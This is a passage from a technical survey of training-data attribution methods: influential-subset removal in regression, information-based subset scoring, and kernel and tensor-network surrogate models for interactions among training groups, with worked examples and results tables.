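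In the mouse data, about 99.5% of the cells have no recorded activity for one of the two genes, so a few cells determine the slope. Removing 172 cells changes it from 0.536 to −0.003. Gurobi also selected 172 cells, but its set was slightly different and left the slope just above zero, at 0.0015.

The one-pass check estimates how many points must be removed to change a result using the same approximation that was wrong about the Ames houses. This weakens a common defence of the check, made in the single-cell study, that the approximation becomes unreliable only when so many points must be removed that nobody would worry about the result.

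The adaptive search with exact effects was the only method that passed every test. Huang and colleagues could make it fail with artificial data but found no realistic example of failure. They recommend it for linear regression, along with plotting the data, since the influential points in their examples are easy to see.

It is also affordable there. With 75,000 points and 50 inputs, the run times on a laptop were:

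| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| One-pass, influence scores | 0.03 |
| One-pass, exact single effects | 0.05 |
| Adaptive, influence scores | 63 |
| Adaptive, exact single effects | 76 |
| Gurobi without a starting solution | 238 |
| NetApprox | 3,590 |

Gurobi with a starting solution already took more than an hour with 10 inputs. For models without a shortcut like the leverage formula, exact adaptive search takes a lot of computation, because every step refits the model once for each remaining point, leaving that point out. Removing 10 points out of 1,000 would take almost 10,000 fits. Influence scores reduce this to about one fit per removed point.

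### An exact method for one coefficient

For a regression with one input and no intercept, the most influential set can be found exactly in a fraction of a second. Konrad and Kuschnig start from their ratio for the change in the slope, Σ_S x_i r_i / Σ_rest x_i². The numerator is the removed points' *score*, and the denominator is the remaining points' *curvature*.

The search uses a method that Dinkelbach published in 1967 for maximising ratios. Suppose the best change found so far is η. Another set S beats it if

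Σ_S x_i r_i > η Σ_rest x_i², or equivalently Σ_S (x_i r_i + η x_i²) > η Σ_all x_i².

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the same for every set, and the left-hand side is a sum with one term per point. The k points with the largest values of x_i r_i + η x_i² therefore maximize the left-hand side. The algorithm selects these points, calculates the change their removal causes, uses it as the new η and repeats until the set stays the same. At that point, no other set of k points causes a change larger than η, so the selected set is optimal.

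In the ten-point example, with two removals, the search goes as follows:

1. At η = 0, the point (1, −3) has a value of 3 and each point at (2, −1) has a value of 2. The algorithm selects (1, −3) and one of the copies, which changes the slope by 0.45.
2. At η = 0.45, the values are 3.45 and 3.82. The algorithm now selects both copies, which change the slope by 0.50.
3. At η = 0.50, the values are 3.5 and 4. The selection doesn't change, and the search ends.

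At η = 0, this is the one-pass search by influence scores. Later rounds add a bonus for points that keep the slope from changing, and the bonus grows with the change already achieved. Interactions can therefore affect which points are chosen, even though each round only sorts individual values.

Konrad and Kuschnig checked the algorithm against full enumeration on datasets of up to 50 points, removing up to three points. It found the best set in every one of more than 10,000 simulations per design, while the adaptive search sometimes missed it. With a million points and 100,000 removals, the algorithm typically took less than 0.2 seconds. Across all sizes in that benchmark, it took a median of three rounds and a maximum of six.

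The guarantee doesn't cover a full refit when the regression has an intercept or other inputs. The method first regresses these out of x and y, then keeps the results fixed while it removes points, whereas a full refit would update them too. In the five-point example, subtracting the averages first and then removing x = 2 gives a slope of 0.67, but refitting the whole line gives 1.00. The difference is usually small when the removed points are a small part of the data and have low leverage. The method also doesn't extend directly to non-linear models or to targets with several components.

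### Best sets that are not nested

An adaptive search builds each larger set by adding to a smaller one, so it can't find the best set of every size unless those sets are *nested*, each containing the smaller ones. Konrad and Kuschnig traced the best sets of increasing size in seven trials of small loans, including the Mexican one, and found that they were often not nested. Removing one observation flips the sign of the estimated effect in two of the trials, and removing 15 is enough in all seven.

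In a trial of loans in Mongolia, the best sets to remove to raise the loans' estimated effect were often not nested, but their membership mostly changed little from one size to the next. The sets found by the adaptive search shared fewer and fewer members with the best sets as they grew, yet removing them still raised the estimate by close to the maximum amount. For lowering the estimate, the best set changed abruptly at one size and stayed different at larger sizes. The adaptive search couldn't drop its earlier choices, and it fell further behind as more points were removed.

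Except in the Mongolia trial, the adaptive search usually came close to the largest effect, even where it chose different points. The same was true in about 30 further datasets. The search is therefore more reliable for judging how fragile an estimate is than for identifying the observations responsible, which matters to an analyst who wants to check suspicious records.

Even when the most influential set is found exactly, its effect must be compared with what chance would produce, because the largest effect among billions of sets tends to be large even in ordinary data. *Testing Most Influential Sets* provides a statistical test for linear regression. It sets aside the suspect set, divides the remaining data into blocks, and finds the most influential set in each block. The distribution of these maximum effects gives the probability of an effect as large as the observed one. Very large effects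 can occur by chance if the set size stays fixed as the data grow and the inputs or errors have heavy tails. They are much rarer if the tails are light or the set grows slowly with the data, so the same observed effect is then stronger evidence of a problem.

### Scoring whole subsets by information

For neural networks, *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* replaces the change in a prediction with a change in uncertainty. It approximates the trained network by a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a variance to each prediction. Two examples count as similar if the network's output on them has similar gradients with respect to the parameters. The *information loss* of a subset is the increase in uncertainty about a test prediction when the subset is missing:

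information loss = ½ log(variance without the subset / variance with all the data).

This score accounts for interactions, such as redundancy between near-duplicates. But it doesn't use the training labels or show whether the removal would raise or lower the prediction.

Information loss doesn't have diminishing returns, and calculating it involves the whole remaining dataset. The paper therefore also proposes *information gain*, the reduction in uncertainty from training on the subset alone. A greedy search repeatedly adds the example that most reduces the remaining variance. A faster version subtracts the part of the test example's gradient that the selected examples already explain, then looks for the training gradient most aligned with what is left. A standard vector database can do this lookup quickly.

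Contrary to what the paper states, information gain doesn't always have diminishing returns, so the 63% guarantee doesn't apply in general. The exception is when training examples complement each other. Suppose the test prediction depends on an unknown quantity a, one training example reveals a + b, and another reveals b, where a and b are independent. The second example gives no information about a on its own, but it becomes useful once the first is known.

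The two scores can also conflict. Information gain favours varied examples, since a near-duplicate of a selected example adds little, but eliminating a redundant cluster's contribution requires removing every example in the cluster. The paper justifies the substitution by proving that the two scores agree when the assumed noise in the data is large. In that limit, both reduce to a sum of squared similarities to the test example, so they agree where the interactions among training examples vanish.

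The experiments support the distinction between removing and adding examples. In the removal tests, each method selected training images from the same class as a correctly classified test image. The researchers then retrained the model without those images and counted the new errors. On Fashion-MNIST, removing the images selected by either score caused more errors than removing those selected by the other methods. TRAK was close behind the two scores on CIFAR-10. On a language task with BERT, influence functions performed best when few examples were removed.

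In another test, the researchers planted a small pattern in 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave those images wrong labels. Each test image with the pattern had 50 relevant training images to find. Information loss found all of them and information gain found 97.4%, compared with 5.8% for influence functions. But comparing the network's internal representations found 98.5%, so a method can do well on this test without modelling interactions.

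The order reversed when the goal was to choose 500 CIFAR-10 images to train on. Images chosen by information gain gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for random selection and 23.2% for influence functions. Information loss did markedly worse than information gain. Much of the additive methods' shortfall came from unbalanced classes, as in Heo and colleagues' selection experiments. Balancing the classes improved these methods' accuracy considerably, but it remained below that of information gain.

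The computation is similar to that of other gradient-based methods. One extra pass over the training set, about as much work as one epoch of training, stores a compressed gradient for each example (4,096 numbers in the vision experiments). Each greedy step then searches these stored gradients, so retraining is needed only to measure the actual effect of the removal.

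## Surrogate models that learn interactions from retraining

A linear datamodel has one coefficient for each training unit. The obvious way to include interactions is to add a coefficient for every pair of units, and perhaps every triple, but the number of coefficients then grows quickly with the number of units.

| Units | Linear | With pairs | With pairs and triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 25 | 301 | 2,325 |
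| 1,000 | 1,001 | 500,501 | 166,667,501 |

Without a penalty on the coefficients, a regression needs at least as many training runs as coefficients. For 1,000 units, the pair model would need more runs than the 300,000 that Ilyas and colleagues did on random halves of CIFAR-10. Treating each of the 50,000 training images as a unit would give about 1.25 billion pairs.

Fewer runs can be enough if most interactions are close to zero, as *ProxySPEX* assumes. It fits a sequence of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. A tree that splits on the presence of image i and then on the presence of image j can represent an interaction between them, and an exact formula converts the trees into Fourier coefficients. As a rule of thumb, the method samples 2 to 8 times n log₂ n subsets for n units, which is 220 to 880 subsets for 24 units and 20,000 to 80,000 for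 1,000 units. The rule comes from experiments that hide parts of a language model's input, which takes far less compute than retraining. For all the CIFAR-10 images, even the low end of this range is about 1.6 million subsets, five times the number of networks available. The trees also work less well when a large set interacts but the smaller sets inside it have no visible effect.

Most work on interactions therefore bundles examples into groups, data sources or tasks, each treated as one unit. Bundling also makes joint removals easier to observe. Random subsets seldom leave out every member of a large group, and Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the number of training runs needed to observe the group's joint effect can grow exponentially with its size. If the group forms one unit, a run that leaves out a random 30% of the units has a 30% chance of leaving out the whole group. However, the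 surrogate can't show how examples inside a bundle interact.

### Kernel surrogates

Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, begin by working out what a linear surrogate does with interactions it can't represent. Suppose each unit enters a training subset with probability p, and interactions among three or more units are negligible. Their result then simplifies to

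weight of unit i ≈ −(single removal effect of i) − (1 − p) × (sum of i's interactions with the other units).

A redundant pair might raise accuracy by 0.30 when either or both units are present, and a complementary pair only when both are. In the redundant pair, each single removal effect is 0 and the interaction is −0.30. In the complementary pair, each single removal effect is −0.30 and the interaction is +0.30. At p = 0.5, the formula gives every unit in both pairs a weight of 0.15. The linear surrogate therefore correctly predicts that removing either whole pair lowers accuracy by 0.30, but the redundant and complementary pairs can't be identified from its weights.

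To capture such differences, Zhang and colleagues use *kernel ridge regression*, which predicts the outcome for a new subset from its similarity to subsets already tried. Write each subset as a vector s with a 1 for every unit present and a 0 for every unit absent. The similarity of two subsets is

k(s, s′) = exp(−γ × number of units on which they differ),

a measure known as the radial basis function (RBF) kernel. With 25 units and γ = 1/25, subsets that differ on five units have a similarity of 0.82, and subsets that differ on ten have a similarity of 0.67. If F(s₁), …, F(s_m) are the outcomes of m training runs, the surrogate is

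g(s) = Σ θ_i k(s_i, s), with θ = (K + λI)⁻¹F.

K is the m × m matrix of similarities among the subsets tried, F is the list of outcomes, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how strongly the method favours smooth functions over an exact fit. The surrogate has one coefficient per training run, regardless of the number of units.

The kernel can represent interactions of every order because it is a product of one factor per unit, but it penalises interactions among more units more heavily. At γ = 1/25, each further unit in a Fourier term makes the penalty on its squared coefficient about 50 times larger. Zhang and colleagues prove that the kernel can exactly match any set of outcomes once every subset has been tried, but this doesn't establish how well it predicts untried subsets.

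### Estimating outcomes without retraining

The kernel still needs an outcome for every subset in its training data. Zhang and colleagues estimate these outcomes in four steps:

1. Calculate the starting model's output and its gradient once for each training and test example.
2. Compress every gradient with the same random projection.
3. For each subset, treat the model's outputs as linear in its parameters and find the parameter shift that best fits the subset's labels. For classification, this is a logistic regression with the compressed gradients as inputs.
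4. Use that shift to estimate the outputs and loss on the test examples.

Each logistic regression takes only seconds to fit. Because step 3 fits new parameters for every subset, the estimated outcomes still include the interactions that occur in logistic regression. They omit any interactions that arise because the network's gradients change during training.

The linear approximation differed from the actual model outputs by about 1.0% on CIFAR-10, 2.4% on modular arithmetic, and 0.5% or less on in-context learning and robot control. For in-context learning, the units are worked examples in a language model's prompt, so the method approximates the effect of changing the prompt while the parameters stay fixed. These percentages are relative to the whole output. Removing one unit may change that output only slightly, so a 1% error could still matter.

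### Kernel surrogates against linear ones

The units in these experiments were 50 random batches of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 25 blocks of arithmetic problems grouped by the size of the numbers, 50 example prompts, and ten robot tasks. Zhang and colleagues compared the surrogates by their residual errors, which are meaningful to compare only within a row.

| Data | Linear surrogate | Degree-1 kernel | Degree-2 kernel | Degree-3 kernel | RBF kernel |
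|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Modular arithmetic | 4.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| In-context learning | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Robot control | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The RBF kernel had the lowest error or tied for it every time, but interactions don't account for the whole gain. The degree-1 kernel is additive, like the linear surrogate, and differs from it only in how it is fitted. On modular arithmetic, switching from the linear surrogate to the degree-1 kernel accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement from 4.6 to 1.5. On CIFAR-10, the same switch accounts for less than a fifth of the improvement, so the evidence for interactions is much stronger there.

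The gains in rank correlation were smaller. On modular addition, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) rose from 0.18 to 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.12 across five runs. It rose from 0.44 to 0.52 on a quadratic arithmetic task, from 0.43 to 0.54 for prompts about coin flips, and from 0.76 to 0.80 for robot control. Zhang and colleagues sampled only 50 subsets for each arithmetic task and fit the surrogates on 40 of them, which left few for testing.

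The linear surrogate's accuracy also depended on the optimiser. Training a network on the quadratic task with ordinary gradient descent increased the curvature of its loss, and the linear surrogate's LDS eventually fell to 0.01. Two optimisers that favour flat minima kept the curvature low and the LDS roughly constant. The kernel surrogate fitted well in all three cases.

### Interaction degree and rank

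The outcomes for all subsets of d units form a d-dimensional table, or *tensor*, with two positions along each dimension, one for present and one for absent. Heidari and colleagues assume that this tensor has a compact structure, which lets their *tensor network datamodels* fill in the whole table from a few observed entries.

Suppose a model answers a question only if units 1, 2, 3 and 4 are all present, so that

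v = z₁z₂z₃z₄,

where z_i is 1 if unit i is present and 0 otherwise. The interaction degree is four, so no model limited to pairs and triples can represent this function exactly. With 24 units, a model with every term up to degree four has 12,951 coefficients. But the function is a single product with one simple factor per unit, and in this sense it has *rank* one.

More generally, the *CP rank* of a function is the smallest number R of products needed to write it as

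v(z) = Σ_r Π_j (α_rj + β_rj z_j),

where r runs over the R products and j over the d units. This form, the CP decomposition, has 2dR numbers to fit. With 24 units and eight products, that is 384 numbers, compared with 2,325 for all terms up to triples, yet it can include interactions among all 24 units.

A function can also have a low degree and a high rank. The sum z₁ + z₂ + … + z₂₄ has degree one but CP rank 24. Two products with large, nearly cancelling coefficients can approximate the sum arbitrarily closely, but a penalty on large coefficients discourages them. A low-rank CP model is therefore not simply a linear model with extra terms.

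The other version, a *tensor train*, puts the units in a fixed order and multiplies one matrix per unit:

v(z) = M₁(z₁) M₂(z₂) … M_d(z_d), with M_j(z_j) = A_j + z_j B_j.

The first matrix is a row and the last is a column, so the result is a single number. The *tensor-train ranks* are the sizes of the matrices, and they limit how many numbers carry information from earlier units to later ones. A plain sum needs ranks of only two, for the running total and a constant.

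### Complementary and interchangeable groups have low rank

Heidari and colleagues prove that both complementary and redundant groups can produce high degree with low rank. Suppose there are m queries, and the model answers query a exactly when every group in a set P_a is present. If query a has positive weight c_a, the target is

v(S) = Σ_a c_a × (1 if S contains all of P_a, otherwise 0).

The degree is the size of the largest P_a. The CP rank is at most m, because each query needs one product, and it is exactly m if no two queries share a group. If one query needs groups 1–4 and another needs groups 5–8, the degree is four and the rank is two. If each needed ten groups, the degree would rise to ten but the rank would still be two.

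Now suppose a query needs k facts, and any group in a set G_h can supply fact h. If no group supplies two of the facts, the query succeeds when

Π_h [1 − Π_{j in G_h} (1 − z_j)] = 1.

The degree is the total number of groups that supply any of the facts. The CP rank is 2^m, where m is the number of facts with more than one supplier. The tensor-train ranks are at most two if each fact's suppliers are next to each other in the ordering, because the matrices then carry only two numbers forward, one for whether the groups so far have supplied all the earlier facts and one for whether they have done so but not yet supplied the current one. The ranks can be higher if the suppliers are scattered.

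These results hold for all-or-nothing rules, so whether low rank helps with real training outcomes is an empirical question.

### The 24-group reasoning task

Heidari and colleagues built a task to match this theory. Each query gives a starting number and three symbols, each of which stands for adding a fixed amount. For example, if the starting number is 2 and the symbols add 4, 7 and 3, the steps are 2 + 4 = 6, 6 + 7 = 13 and 13 + 3 = 16. Totals above 30 wrap around to 0. The model has to learn what each symbol means from separate examples and then combine the steps.

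Each of the ten sequences had three symbols. For each of two symbols, three interchangeable groups supplied the same training examples, while the background data always included examples of the third. The ideal rule for one sequence therefore involves six groups and has degree six, CP rank four and tensor-train ranks of two.

Heidari and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on each random subset of the 24 groups, including each group with probability one half. The surrogates predicted the log-probability of the correct final answer, averaged over all 31 starting numbers, and all of them adjusted for the number of groups present. The researchers set aside a fifth of the observed subsets to choose each surrogate's settings and tested the predictions on 256 other subsets. In the table, always predicting the average outcome would give a normalised error of 1.

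| Surrogate | Error, 256 subsets | Error, 512 subsets | Error, 1,024 subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.749 | 0.687 | 0.669 |
| Degree-2 | 0.626 | 0.467 | 0.348 |
| Degree-3 | 0.669 | 0.510 | 0.342 |
| Degree-3, few terms | 0.859 | 0.635 | 0.271 |
| RBF kernel | 0.562 | 0.386 | 0.257 |
| CP tensor | 0.490 | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| Tensor train | 0.472 | 0.188 | 0.071 |

With 512 subsets, both tensor models were more accurate than any other surrogate was with 1,024, which is only 0.006% of the possible subsets. With 256 subsets, their advantage over the RBF kernel was much smaller.

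The Fourier weights of the ideal rule help explain the other errors. With unlimited training runs, the best linear surrogate would leave 60% of the variance unexplained, the best degree-2 surrogate 19% and the best degree-3 surrogate 3%. These limits are only a guide, because the actual target is a log-probability, but they suggest that the linear surrogate, with an error of 0.669, was already close to its limit. They also suggest that the degree-3 surrogate was far from its limit because it had to fit 2,325 coefficients with only about 819 subsets.

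Some of the tensor models' success may depend on knowledge that an analyst wouldn't have. The tensor train's two candidate orderings were a shuffled one and one that used the known links between groups and symbols. A third tensor model, which arranges the units in a tree, still had an error of 0.766 with 1,024 subsets, so a low-rank structure doesn't guarantee a good fit.

### Predicting joint removals

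Removing one group from the full training set changes nothing in this task, because two other groups contain the same examples and training uses only one copy of each. But removing all three groups that contain a symbol's examples prevents the model from learning that symbol.

For each of the 20 symbols in turn, Heidari and colleagues removed all the suppliers and compared the change in log-probability with the predictions of surrogates fitted to 1,024 subsets. They also removed each group alone.

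| Surrogate | Error for joint removals | Error for single removals |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups only | 3.70 | 0.56 |
| Linear | 2.74 | 1.18 |
| Degree-2 | 2.13 | 0.96 |
| Degree-3 | 3.87 | 1.33 |
| Degree-3, few terms | 6.29 | 3.14 |
| RBF kernel | 2.10 | 1.01 |
| CP tensor | 1.94 | 0.78 |
| Tensor train | 1.40 | 0.56 |

The errors are root-mean-square errors in natural-log units. Both degree-3 surrogates predicted joint removals worse than a baseline that ignored which groups were missing, even though the one with few terms was more accurate than the degree-2 surrogate on random subsets. The random subsets contained about 12 groups on average, while a joint removal leaves 21, so all the surrogates had to extrapolate. With only 256 training subsets, the RBF kernel had a lower joint-removal error than the tensor train (2.08 versus 2.61).

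### Recovering interactions and selecting data

A surrogate that describes interactions better doesn't always choose better training data. Heidari and colleagues tested this on a version of the task with 12 groups, where each query depends on three symbols and two groups supply each symbol. Of the 220 possible sets of three groups, only eight are complete, covering all three of a query's symbols.

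They used each surrogate to rank the 220 triples by predicted three-way interaction, to choose sets of four groups by predicted outcome, and to choose the three groups with the highest individual Shapley values. In the table, a recovery score of 1 means that all the complete triples came first, and a random ranking would score about 0.04.

| Surrogate | Recovery of complete triples | Complete sets chosen by predicted outcome | Complete sets chosen by Shapley values |
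|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.055 | 63% | 35% |
| Degree-2 | 0.052 | 95% | 45% |
| Degree-3 | 0.318 | 100% | 20% |
| RBF kernel | 0.089 | 100% | 20% |
| Tensor train | 0.762 | 98% | 40% |

The tensor train was by far the best surrogate at finding complementary groups, while the RBF kernel hardly found them at all. Yet on the 24-group task, with 1,024 subsets and one random seed, the RBF and degree-3 surrogates' top-ranked subset was complete for all ten sequences, compared with eight for the tensor train. Data selection only requires a surrogate to rank good subsets above bad ones, so its other errors do little harm.

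Choosing groups by Shapley value was much less reliable, partly because a set of three has no room for a redundant group. Two groups that supply the same symbol can both score high, so the selection can include both and miss another symbol. A linear surrogate with a tensor-train correction did best, at 60%, but the methods' ranking changed with the number of training runs. With 64 new subsets instead of 160, the degree-3 surrogate reached 75%.

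### Tests on less contrived data

For the Sport–Music task, Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned a larger pretrained language model, Qwen2-7B, which has seven billion parameters. The training documents covered five associations between a sport and a type of music. Each association had one group of four sport documents and one group of four music documents, for a total of ten groups. Another 80 documents were always present.

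They ran 96 fine-tunings covering 88 different subsets, and divided the subsets into fitting and test data in 15 ways. The average share of variance that each surrogate explained in the test outcomes was:

| Surrogate | R² |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.579 |
| Linear with matched sport–music pairs | 0.556 |
| Degree-2 | 0.565 |
| CP tensor, one fit | 0.668 |
| CP tensor, average of several fits | 0.734 |

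Adding pair terms didn't improve on the linear surrogate, even when they were restricted to the matching groups. The tensor model did better than the linear surrogate, but its lead is uncertain. The standard deviation across splits was 0.084 for the single CP fit and 0.048 for the linear surrogate, and all the splits reused the same fine-tunings. Choosing the best of eight CP fits gave 0.616, less than the single fit. The averaged model needs no extra fine-tuning, but the comparison doesn't include averaged versions of the other surrogates.

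On AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories, the gains were small. Heidari and colleagues divided training articles into eight groups that differed in length, duplication, label errors and mix of categories. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on all 256 combinations of these groups, with six sizes of adapter (a small set of trainable parameters) and three random seeds, for 4,608 runs.

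With 128 observed combinations, the median relative error in estimated Shapley values was 0.329 for the tensor train, 0.337 for the RBF kernel and 0.356 for the linear surrogate. KernelSHAP, which is designed specifically to estimate Shapley values, had an error of 0.123. When Heidari and colleagues combined the results for different numbers of observations, the RBF kernel and the surrogates of limited degree did better than the tensor models at every adapter size.

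The same articles produced large interactions with a simpler model and different groups. Heidari and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier, which works from word counts, on ten groups, each containing articles from a single category. With 512 of the 1,024 possible subsets observed, the linear surrogate still had a normalised error of 0.479, compared with 0.034 for the RBF kernel, 0.014 for the CP tensor and 0.041 for the tensor train. The groups probably interact so strongly because each category has two or three groups, which makes those groups redundant with one another.

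On data from wearable motion sensors, the most accurate surrogate depended on the number of training runs. With 128 of 1,024 subsets, a polynomial surrogate had the lowest error, 0.671, and the tensor models' errors were 0.743 or higher. With 512 subsets, the tensor models' errors fell to 0.175 and 0.151, while the polynomial's was 0.706 and the RBF kernel's was 0.382.

### Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

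The interaction between two units can change when other units are added or removed. For a pair i and j and a set S of other units, it is

Δ(S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S).

The *Banzhaf interaction index* is the plain average of Δ(S) over every possible S. The *Shapley interaction index* first averages over the sets of each size and then averages those results, so every size counts equally. With n units in total, each set S has the weight

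1 / [(n − 1) × (number of sets of size |S| among the other n − 2 units)].

When the outcome is accuracy, a positive index means the pair is complementary on average, and a negative index means it is redundant. Hammoudeh and Lowd negate the loss in their definition so that the index has the same meaning for loss. For three or more units, both indices average the corresponding alternating sum, which adds and subtracts the outcomes for all combinations of those units.

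Suppose there are four interchangeable groups a, b, c and d. Accuracy is 0.80 if at least two are present and 0.50 otherwise.

| Other groups present | Neither a nor b | Only a | Only b | Both a and b | Interaction of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.30 |
| c | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| d | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| c and d | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

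The Banzhaf index is (0.30 − 0.30 − 0.30 + 0)/4 = −0.075. The Shapley index is 0, the mean of the averages for zero, one and two other groups (+0.30, −0.30 and 0). Neither index shows that a and b are complementary when they are alone and redundant when one other group is present. In the full training set, their interaction is zero.

A fitted tensor train gives these indices without going through every subset. The Banzhaf index for i and j is the product of one matrix per unit. For i and j, that matrix is the difference between the unit's "present" and "absent" versions, and for every other unit it is the average of the two. The Shapley index is found by repeating the calculation with the other units' inclusion probability ranging from 0 to 1 and averaging the results.

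### Checking the indices against every subset

With eight groups, one can train a model on each of the 256 combinations and calculate every index exactly. Heidari and colleagues did this for a small statistical model that learns relations between 11 items. To answer a query, the model has to apply relations A, B and C in turn. Two groups covered A, one covered B, one covered C, and the other four covered unrelated relations.

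If the target were 1 for success and 0 for failure, the Banzhaf index would be +0.75 for the pair B and C, which are both essential and together complete the chain whenever at least one A group is present. It would be −0.25 for the two A groups and +0.25 for B paired with either A group. The actual target was the log-probability of the correct answer.

They fitted each surrogate to random samples of the outcomes and compared its indices with the exact values. With 32 outcomes, the CP tensor was about as accurate as the regression surrogates. With 64, it had the lowest average error for individual Shapley values and for the Shapley interactions of both pairs and triples. One set of 64 training runs was therefore enough to estimate all three, though the problem closely matches the structure the CP tensor assumes.

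### Interactions that change sign during training

The same pair can be complementary early in training and redundant later. In a separate experiment, Heidari and colleagues trained models to work out arithmetic expressions step by step. They grouped the training expressions by number of operators, from two to five, and split each group into random halves. They trained on all 256 combinations of the eight half-groups with three random seeds, measured accuracy every two passes through the data, and calculated the Banzhaf indices directly from the results.

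The two halves of the five-operator data were complementary for accuracy on five-operator expressions around the time the models began to learn the task. By the end of training they were redundant, with an index of about −0.20 (−0.22 to −0.17 across seeds). A likely reason is that the models needed both halves at first, but could learn the task from either one with further training.

Interactions accounted for about 66% of the variance in accuracy across the 256 combinations at one point in training, and about 22% by the end. The part that a linear surrogate missed had a simple structure. Wherever Heidari and colleagues split the ordered list of groups in two, a rank-four approximation kept at least 96% of that part's sum of squares throughout the period they reported.
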